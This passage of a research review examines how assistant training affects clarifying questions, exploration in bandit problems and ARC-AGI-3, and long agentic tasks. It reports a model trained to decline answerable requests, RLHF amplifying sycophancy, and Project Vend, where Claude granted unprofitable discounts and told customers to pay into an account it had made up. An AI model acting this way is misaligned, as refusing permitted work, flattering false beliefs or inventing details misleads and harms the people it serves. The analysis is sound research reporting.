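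This comparison doesn't prove that waiting causes success, since models may wait more often on problems that are easier for other reasons. But the answers show signs of patching. On several tasks they grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones written from a single message. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their replies were a third longer.

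Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that listed all the pieces again. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. It averaged 90.9 when the same list was the only message, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points after the user had repeated everything. They advise users to open a new conversation and put the whole request in the first message.

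The test measures whether a model waits for the full request more than whether it asks for missing details. The simulated user reveals another piece each turn whether or not the model asks for it, so a model could do well by replying "go on" until it recognized that the request was complete. The simulated user also doesn't get annoyed or give up, which is one reason the team thinks real conversations go worse.

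### How much of the gap remains

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including two from 2026. The average drop was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o was also tested in the original study, which makes it a useful baseline. Luna's drop was about 70% as large as GPT-4o's, so the gap has shrunk but most of it remains.

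*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found a smaller average drop of 11.7% in ten models that looked up documents to answer factual questions. Luna lost 5.4 F1 points and Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7, although Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled.

However, this drop came from the rewording, which made the document search less accurate. The models lost slightly more on average when all the pieces arrived in one message than when they were spread over turns, because searching again at each turn recovered some of what the first search had missed. Without any documents, the models lost 4.0 points, 2.5 from the rewording and 1.5 from spreading the pieces over turns.

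Models' answers also get worse as conversations with patients continue. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But the later questions may simply be harder, and the benchmark has no single-message version of them for comparison.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

If next-turn ratings are the problem, the obvious remedy is to reward a reply for where it leads. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is:

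average over simulated continuations of R*( whole conversation | g )

Here g is the user's goal and R* measures how well the whole conversation serves it. A clarifying question can now score higher than a guess, as in the football example, provided that the simulated user responds as a real user would.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, directly reward a model for holding back an answer when part of the request is missing. They use reinforcement learning on whole conversations in which requests arrive in pieces. In most conversations, the model eventually gets every piece and earns a reward for a correct final answer. In the rest, some pieces never arrive, and the model earns the reward only by declining to answer. Training starts with complete requests and moves to requests split into more pieces as the model improves.

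Qwen3-8B's performance over several turns rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its single-message performance, and it recognized incomplete requests 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show that the balance between the two rewards is delicate.

| Share of training conversations with missing pieces | Multi-turn score as a share of single-message score | Held back when the request was incomplete |
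|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model withhold answers less often. Training it on too many incomplete conversations taught it to decline requests it could have answered.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed more of the gap by training a model to answer as it would if it had received the whole request at once. They first used SFT to teach it to wait or ask for missing information. They then gave one copy of the model all the pieces in a single message and another copy the same pieces over several turns, and trained the second copy to match the first's token probabilities on the final answer. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B's multi-turn score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its original single-message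 score of 71.5%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method closed between 75% and 100% of the gap.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the first step alone reached only 55.6%, partly because models then tended to wait too long. Prompts and other fixes that needed no training helped little or made results worse. The smallest model's gain came with a loss of 7.6 points on single-message problems. But the training answers for the final step came from the model itself, so it could already solve these problems and mainly had to learn to do so in conversation.

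### The same questions for everyone

A model can learn to ask questions without learning which ones to ask. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning to find out how users wanted an answer explained. The model could ask five questions, about matters such as humour or formal definitions, and was rewarded only for the final answer. Each simulated user cared about two to four of these matters.

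In one medical example, the trained model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Across four subject areas, when two users answered the same question differently, the model changed its next question between 0% and 28% of the time. In three of the four areas, it satisfied users less than a method that asked nothing and assumed average preferences.

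Bose and colleagues blame the single reward at the end of the conversation, which doesn't show which of the model's five questions was useful. Their alternative first learns from complete user profiles which preferences tend to occur together, then picks the question whose answer would reveal the most about the user's other preferences. It has about 12,000 parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time. However, choosing from a fixed list of questions is an easier task, and its training data label every preference separately.

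They also tested a model trained with *CollabLLM*'s rewards. It adapted its questions fairly often, in 28% to 44% of cases, but satisfied users about as poorly as an untrained model with a prompt. Its questions were mostly generic, about the user's background and learning style. Because the model wasn't trained for this task, the result shows that a general habit of asking doesn't transfer well, but the rewards may still work for their intended purpose.

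### Preference training or long contexts?

Length alone is a poor explanation for the difficulty models have with requests that arrive in parts. Models often use long texts badly, and a conversation grows with every turn, but most of these conversations are short. The mathematics conversations in *Found in Conversation* averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens, which is little for a current model. The content of the conversation may still matter.

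*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this by replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, a small part of a gap that averaged about 19 points. Results varied widely by task. Scores rose 22.3 points on calls to software tools but fell 13.3 on code, where the earlier drafts were evidently useful. In a smaller sample, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply improved scores almost as much as using it once (6.8 points compared with 6.9). This suggests that the content of the earlier replies, rather than their length, lowers scores, although one word repeated many times is very different from normal text.

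Training can also change how well a model uses the same conversation history. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. These models outperformed others trained with the full history, even when both were tested with the full history.

None of this shows that preference training caused the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute it to next-turn rewards, but they tested only finished assistants, as did Laban and colleagues. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, which could come from any stage of training. The Qwen3-1.7B results show that a reward can discourage a model from holding back an answer, but a program that checked answers gave that reward, and it was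 not based on people's preferences. SFT could also contribute if most of its examples pair a complete request with a complete answer.

None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training. The Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues used to trace the loss of variety would allow this comparison. If the drop is already as large after SFT as in the finished assistant, single-turn preferences can't be the main cause. The base model is harder to include because it would need example conversations to follow the chat at all, and those examples would also show it when to wait.

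## Exploring an unfamiliar environment

Asking a clarifying question takes a turn but gets information that improves the final answer. An agent with no user to ask can likewise use a step to open an unfamiliar file or run a test that will probably fail, because the result will help it choose better afterwards. Taking an action to learn from it is called exploration, as distinct from exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far.

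Exploration is useful only if the model can later act on what it learns. Single-turn preference training ends each episode after one reply, so the model never gets to use anything that reply might reveal. As one might expect, early assistants trained this way explored poorly.

### Greedy and exploring choices

Researchers often study exploration with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent has several buttons and a fixed number of presses. Each button has its own average reward, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent learns nothing about the other buttons by pressing one.

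Regret is the expected reward that the agent gives up by not pressing the best button every time:

regret after T presses = T · μ* − ( μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) )

Here μ* is the average reward of the best button, μ(a₁) is that of the button the agent pressed first, and so on. Suppose button A gives one point 40% of the time and button B gives one point 60% of the time. Each press of A adds 0.2 to the regret, so an agent that presses only A has a regret of 20 after 100 presses.

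A greedy agent presses the button with the highest average so far. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average, and the agent presses the button with the highest total:

score(a) = average reward from a + √( 2 · ln t / n(a) )

Here, t is the number of presses so far and n(a) is how many of those were on button a. Pressing a button shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of the other buttons slowly grow. A button the agent has never pressed has an unlimited bonus, so the agent starts by trying each button once.

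Suppose A happens to give a reward on its first press and B doesn't. The table shows what a UCB agent does from there and what a greedy agent would do with the same evidence.

| Presses so far | A's average | A's score | B's average | B's score | Greedy choice | UCB choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.00 | 1.18 | A | A | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.00 | 1.48 | A | A | 0 |
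| 4 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 1.67 | A | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.37 | 0.50 | 1.77 | B | B | |

The two rules first lead to different choices after four presses. A still has the higher average, but the agent has pressed B only once, so B could easily be better than it looks. The next press of B gives a reward, and now B has the higher average as well. An agent that had been greedy from the start would never have found this out, because once A has given a reward, its average can't fall to zero, and B's average stays at zero until the agent presses B again.

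In the long run, the regret of the UCB rule grows only logarithmically with the number of presses, while the regret of a greedy agent that has settled on the wrong button grows linearly. On the last press, though, the greedy choice is sensible, because the agent will have no chance to use anything it learns by exploring. A model in single-turn training is always in this position, because each episode ends after one response.

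### Early tests with GPT-4

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested three fine-tuned assistants on bandit problems: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B Chat. The main version had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Before each of 100 presses, the model received the instructions and the results so far.

The basic prompt listed every past result and asked the model to choose a button without explaining its choice. Other prompts hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation, replaced the list with each button's press count and average result, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice. The team also tried temperatures of 0 and 1.

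The models failed in two ways. In some runs, the model never pressed the best button again after the early rounds. In others, it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, without using what it had learned. The table compares GPT-4 with three standard algorithms on both failures. One of the algorithms, Thompson sampling, presses each button with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The last column shows the least-used button's share of the presses, scaled so that even pressing scores 100%.

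| Player | Runs with no press of the best button in the second half | Evenness of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 18% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 28% |
| Greedy | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 3% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-4, the same with a reminder to reason | 0% | 33% |

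Only the last prompt avoided both failures. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt, and usually did worse than GPT-4. The reminder mattered because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when it was requested only in the opening instructions. Replacing the summary with the raw list raised the share of failed runs from 3% to 12% in a longer test with 200 presses.

Adding randomness helped little. A higher temperature fixed one run in ten, and asking the model for probabilities replaced one kind of failure with the other. Varied choices are not enough, because to explore well an agent has to try the options it knows least about and then stop trying those that have done badly.

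With the basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for the UCB rule, so it wasn't simply greedy either. It tended to stay with one button for long stretches, even when another had done better so far.

The evidence that the last prompt succeeded is less direct than the table suggests. Its median reward was 0.47, below the basic prompt's 0.63, on a scale where always pressing a worse button scores 0 and always pressing the best one scores 1. With the basic prompt, some runs found the best button by luck and stayed there, and 100 presses were too few for the other runs' losses to outweigh this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore judged the prompts by the two failures, which they argue are better signs of long-run performance. Their longer runs with the basic prompt support this argument. Over 500 presses, more than 60% of the runs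 got stuck, and the rewards fell well below those of UCB and Thompson sampling. The researchers didn't test the successful prompt beyond 200 presses.

Easy problems can hide a model's failure to explore. When one of four buttons gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, GPT-4 did well with most prompts, but so did the greedy algorithm. A developer who tests an agent only on easy problems could therefore wrongly conclude that it explores.

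### Working out the right action and taking another

The summary and the reminder helped GPT-4 work out what the evidence implied. A model can also fail at a later step, by identifying the right action and then taking a different one.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65% when they used written reasoning. Without it, all three tried only about a quarter. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and chose the best of those they had already tried.

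The smallest model also copied whatever action was most common in its history. Schmied and colleagues measured this by writing histories of random presses and repeating the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action as often as 96% of the time, even when that action had a low reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy. They suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, because models trained to imitate recorded behavior often repeat past actions too.

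They then tested whether the largest model would act on what it knew. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but even then it usually took the greedy action instead. In those cases, the paper's main analysis reports 58% greedy choices and 21% right ones, while its introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. They call this failure to act on correct calculations a "knowing-doing gap".

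These percentages partly count the same failure repeatedly. The team called an action greedy if it had the highest UCB score among the buttons the model had already tried. A greedy action can therefore be wrong only when the rule selects an untried button. If the model never presses one of the ten buttons, the rule keeps selecting it, and every later press counts as another failure. The gap is real, but it looks more like a persistent tendency to avoid untried buttons than a general inability to follow a calculation.

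Another test supports this reading. When the experimenters made the agent try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to the UCB algorithm's performance. It could choose well once it had some information about every option, but it didn't tend to collect that information on its own.

A short test can also make greediness look better than it is. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the larger models had lower regret than the UCB algorithm, which used 20 presses to try each button once. The team attributes this to the short test, but it also shows that exploring is sometimes a waste of time.

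### Teaching a model to explore

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on bandit problems, rewarding the reasoning that led to high payouts. Both models' regret fell. The smallest model's coverage first dropped and then rose by about 12 points, to roughly half of the ten buttons. It also copied less. When an action had appeared up to ten times in a row, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still copied heavily after long runs.

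Rewarding exploration directly worked better. The team added one point to the reward whenever the model pressed a button for the first time, and coverage rose to 70%, from 50% with ordinary reinforcement learning. This bonus immediately rewards the model for gathering information that will help later. Rewards for good clarifying questions, like those in the previous section, work similarly.

Supervised fine-tuning worked too. The team fine-tuned the smallest model on 32,000 bandit runs played by the UCB algorithm, and the model's regret came close to the algorithm's. Imitation can therefore teach exploration if the examples contain it, but most conversations with an assistant contain little exploration.

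Written reasoning was important for both exploring and learning to explore. After reinforcement learning without it, the smallest model barely matched the level it had reached by reasoning with no extra training. Raising its reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens during training let it match the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

The training also worked on noughts and crosses, where each move changes the situation. The smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a near-perfect search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing. But it needed a list of the legal moves to do well, so it still depended on being told the rules.

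### Games without instructions

Bandit problems come with a list of possible actions and the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives the player much less information. The player sees a two-dimensional grid and can take a few actions, with no explanation of what they do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones add new mechanics. At least two people without special training solved every game.

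The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model can pass a level and still score poorly if it took many unnecessary actions first. A score of 100% is well above typical human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1% on it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found three common failures.

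The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Knowledge from pretraining usually helps a model get started, but here it made the model confident in a wrong theory of the game.

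The third failure was to pass a level for the wrong reason. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be passed this way, but the second required the real mechanic, which was to match shapes and push them. Opus kept using its original theory and never recovered.

Opus usually settled on one theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often came up with the right theory but kept considering others. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In several of these cases, the model had already explored enough to find the answer. The ARC-AGI-3 games also test whether a model can build a theory, identify a goal and carry out a plan, so a low score doesn't reflect weak exploration alone.

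### Forgetting after every move

Some of the confusion came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its actions back. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and OpenAI investigated why a model that could finish *Pokémon FireRed* did so badly on small puzzles. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

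OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning from step to step and another to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official score of 7.8% came from a different set of games, so it isn't comparable with these figures. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it already used these settings in its own products, and neither gave the model any information about the games.

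ARC Prize had kept its harness simple for a reasonable purpose, to compare models fairly and make their weaknesses visible. But the harness also removed information that the models had learned to rely on. It may have removed some of the theories that Opus and GPT-5.5 seemed to abandon in the replays.

ARC Prize then tested both arrangements itself in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). In its standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

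| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because the model no longer had to reconstruct the game before each move. At medium effort, the adapter also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to about $19,000.

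GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently. ARC Prize reported on launch day that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, so the exact percentage may have changed. Astra turned what it observed into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game. Opus 4.7 had failed at this step, learning what the container and the paint did but not how to use them together.

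### Better memory and better models

The newest models show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) separates some models' scores by harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter but 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

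Both memory and better models contributed to the rise, and memory helped the better model more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 points higher on the public games when it kept its reasoning, but its score of 38.3% was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points, which brought it close to a full score. Memory helps a model much more when the model can form a good theory of the game, because a model with a bad theory mostly remembers its mistakes.

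The headline of Constantin's article, which credits the harness rather than the model, is only partly right. OpenAI's best score under ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, with no adapter in either case. Most of that rise must come from the newer model. Smaller models can still score poorly even when they are recent. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, while the larger Sonnet 5.5 had scored 72.4% in September.

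A harness can supply memory in other ways. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files that remain available when its context fills up. It scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card with no internet access. The system has no separately trained exploration policy, so the model decides what to try next. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together, so the files alone may not explain it.

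NVIDIA (2026) reports a larger jump, from 30% for Claude Opus 5 alone to 100% for the same model inside NVIDIA's AVO agent system. The company attributes the gain to the design of the whole system, which also controls the model's context and tools. The result shows how much a harness can add, but it is weaker evidence about memory than ARC Prize's comparison.

In earlier bandit experiments, GPT-4 explored adequately only when someone else summarized its history. Krishnamurthy and colleagues worried that such summaries would be hard to provide in more complex environments. Current models can write much of the summary themselves if the harness lets them keep it.

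### Was assistant training to blame?

None of these studies compares a base model with the assistant made from it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested finished assistants, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from finished models. Schmied and colleagues compared Gemma 2 before and after reinforcement learning on the task, which shows what extra training can add but not what earlier post-training removed. West and Potts compared base models with assistants and found that the assistants were more predictable in simple games, but those games tested randomness against an opponent, not learning about an unknown environment.

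The argument that assistant training weakens exploration is therefore indirect. Single-turn training doesn't reward a model for gathering information, and preference training makes its choices less varied, which could make it settle on one option too soon. But the bandit results don't fit the second explanation well, because making GPT-4's choices more random hardly helped.

A base model might explore no better than an assistant-tuned one. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next entry in a record, and after twenty presses of a green button, the most likely next entry is often another press. Schmied and colleagues saw this copying in their smallest model and traced it to pretraining. A base model might do well if the record came from a good explorer, but it would then be continuing that explorer's strategy.

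The evidence so far suggests that the early weakness came mostly from a lack of training, though GPT-4 had some ability to explore that its best prompt brought out. Nobody has shown that base models could explore and then lost the skill when they were fine-tuned into assistants. Small models learned to explore better from a modest amount of suitable training, through both imitation and rewards, as one would expect if the skill had been missing from their data.

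The later ARC-AGI-3 results also rule out the strongest version of the claim, that training a model as an assistant prevents it from learning to explore. GPT-6 Astra, a post-trained model, finds its way around unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. The scores can't show whether it learned to do this through better pretraining, reinforcement learning on agent tasks or something else.

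## Carrying out long tasks that put a goal before pleasing people

An agent that has learned how its environment works still has to use that knowledge to achieve a goal. Running a shop, for example, means spending months finding suppliers, tracking stock and setting prices, and refusing customers who want discounts the shop can't afford. Single-turn preference training gives a model little practice at any of this.

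### What a long task requires

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around a model and its harness, which supplies tools, memory and outside information. In the loop, the model plans, acts, observes the result, checks it and adapts.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its success rate rises to about 90%. The agent also has to keep a usable record of what it has done and learned, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

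Refusing people is a less obvious requirement. In a chat, the assistant is usually there to serve the person making the request. An agent that runs a shop or negotiates a purchase also gets requests from people whose interests conflict with its task. A rater who reads one refusal sees that the customer is disappointed but doesn't see what agreeing would have cost, because such losses only show up later in the accounts.

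Early agents built on chat models did badly even when nobody tried to talk them out of their goal. In WebArena, a 2023 test of everyday tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. In SWE-bench, a 2023 test of real problems from software projects, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

### Training on whole episodes

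Developers have since trained models by reinforcement learning on complete attempts at a task. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version used with Qwen and Llama assistants. The model reads a question, reasons about it, writes a search query and reads the results, and it can search again before it answers. Nobody rates the individual searches, but a program gives a reward if the answer exactly matches the correct one and a further reward if the model followed the required format.

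The objective has the same form as in RLHF, but the reply is now the whole sequence of reasoning, searches and answer. GRPO, one of the two algorithms in the study, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

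GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it also reinforces a pointless search if the final answer happens to be right. This should mostly average out over many attempts, because useful actions appear more often in successful ones. If the model makes a mistake and then fixes it, it still gets the full reward for a correct answer, which isn't possible in single-turn training. This kind of training can also weaken safety behaviour the model learned earlier, as Yang and colleagues found with search training.

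Agents now complete many long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes per task.

Other tests are still hard. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists GPT-6 Astra with a pass rate of 28.0% on 30 Android tasks in the same month. Its attempts got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution on average, so a long attempt can be mostly right and still fail. The pass rate is uncertain because there are so few tasks, and the leaderboard gives a range of 13% to 42%.

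### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A model trained on whole episodes has usually also had preference training, which can teach it to agree with people. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms a user's mistaken view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how a bias among raters can pass into the reward model and then grow during optimization.

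Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Suppose also that raters shown one reply of each kind choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. RLHF then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β).

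| KL penalty weight (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is little agreement to multiply. Users are therefore most at risk on questions where the model was already unsure.

Real replies of the same kind get different scores, so the general condition compares averages. Agreement becomes more common if:

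average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(r/β) over corrections

Both averages are over replies from the starting model. With weak optimization, the inequality nearly reduces to a comparison of average rewards, but with strong optimization a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing replies average 0.2, so a developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy. If the starting model agrees half the time, weak optimization (β = 5) does lower agreement slightly, to 49%, but strong optimization (β = 0.5) raises it to 70%.

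The reward can favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs of replies. Which reply it favours depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction, at least when Bradley–Terry describes their choices well. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28. The reward then favours correction, because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

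Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they didn't test this.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

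On the other 60% to 70%, the reward models scored truthful replies higher. When the team drew several replies from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more replies increased agreement on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second. Overall, an RLHF version of the model agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT version did.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. In the example with the 55% preference, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the gap and return the model to its original 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it. They prove that the correction changes the RLHF model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they haven't trained a model with it.

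### A shop that gave discounts

The same tendency to please users could lead an assistant both to endorse false beliefs and to grant discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, tested an assistant in a job where pleasing people could lose money. Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with the evaluation company Andon Labs to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude's instructions were to make a profit. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to it on Slack and immediately tried to make it misbehave.

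The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving them many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claude praised the point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

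Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the business did much better. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made Claude check prices and delivery times before answering requests. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes. Late in the phase, few weeks ended in a loss.

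Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

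Both agents were also easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper believed an employee who claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager.

### Eagerness to please or poor tools?

In the first report, Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on inadequate prompts and tools, and speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude too willing to grant requests. By the second, Anthropic suspected that this training had caused many of the problems, and that the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

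Some of Claude's mistakes had nothing to do with being nice, and a less helpful model could easily have made them too. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind, though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. For a time, Claude also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

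The leniency is harder to attribute to missing tools. Claude had heard the argument against the staff discount before it went back to offering discounts, although Anthropic says memory was a serious problem in this phase, so Claude may have lost track of its decision to stop. The manager is a clearer case because it set strict financial goals and told the shopkeeper not to accept a margin below 50%, then approved about eight in nine of the requests for leniency that it decided. Some of those requests may have been reasonable, since real shops also give refunds, but approving so many contrasts sharply with its own instructions.

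During the first phase, Claude did refuse customers who ordered sensitive items or asked for instructions on making harmful substances. Developers train assistants to refuse such requests, but a request for 10% off doesn't resemble them. Claude may have had the general ability to refuse but lacked practice at refusing harmless requests for the sake of a goal.

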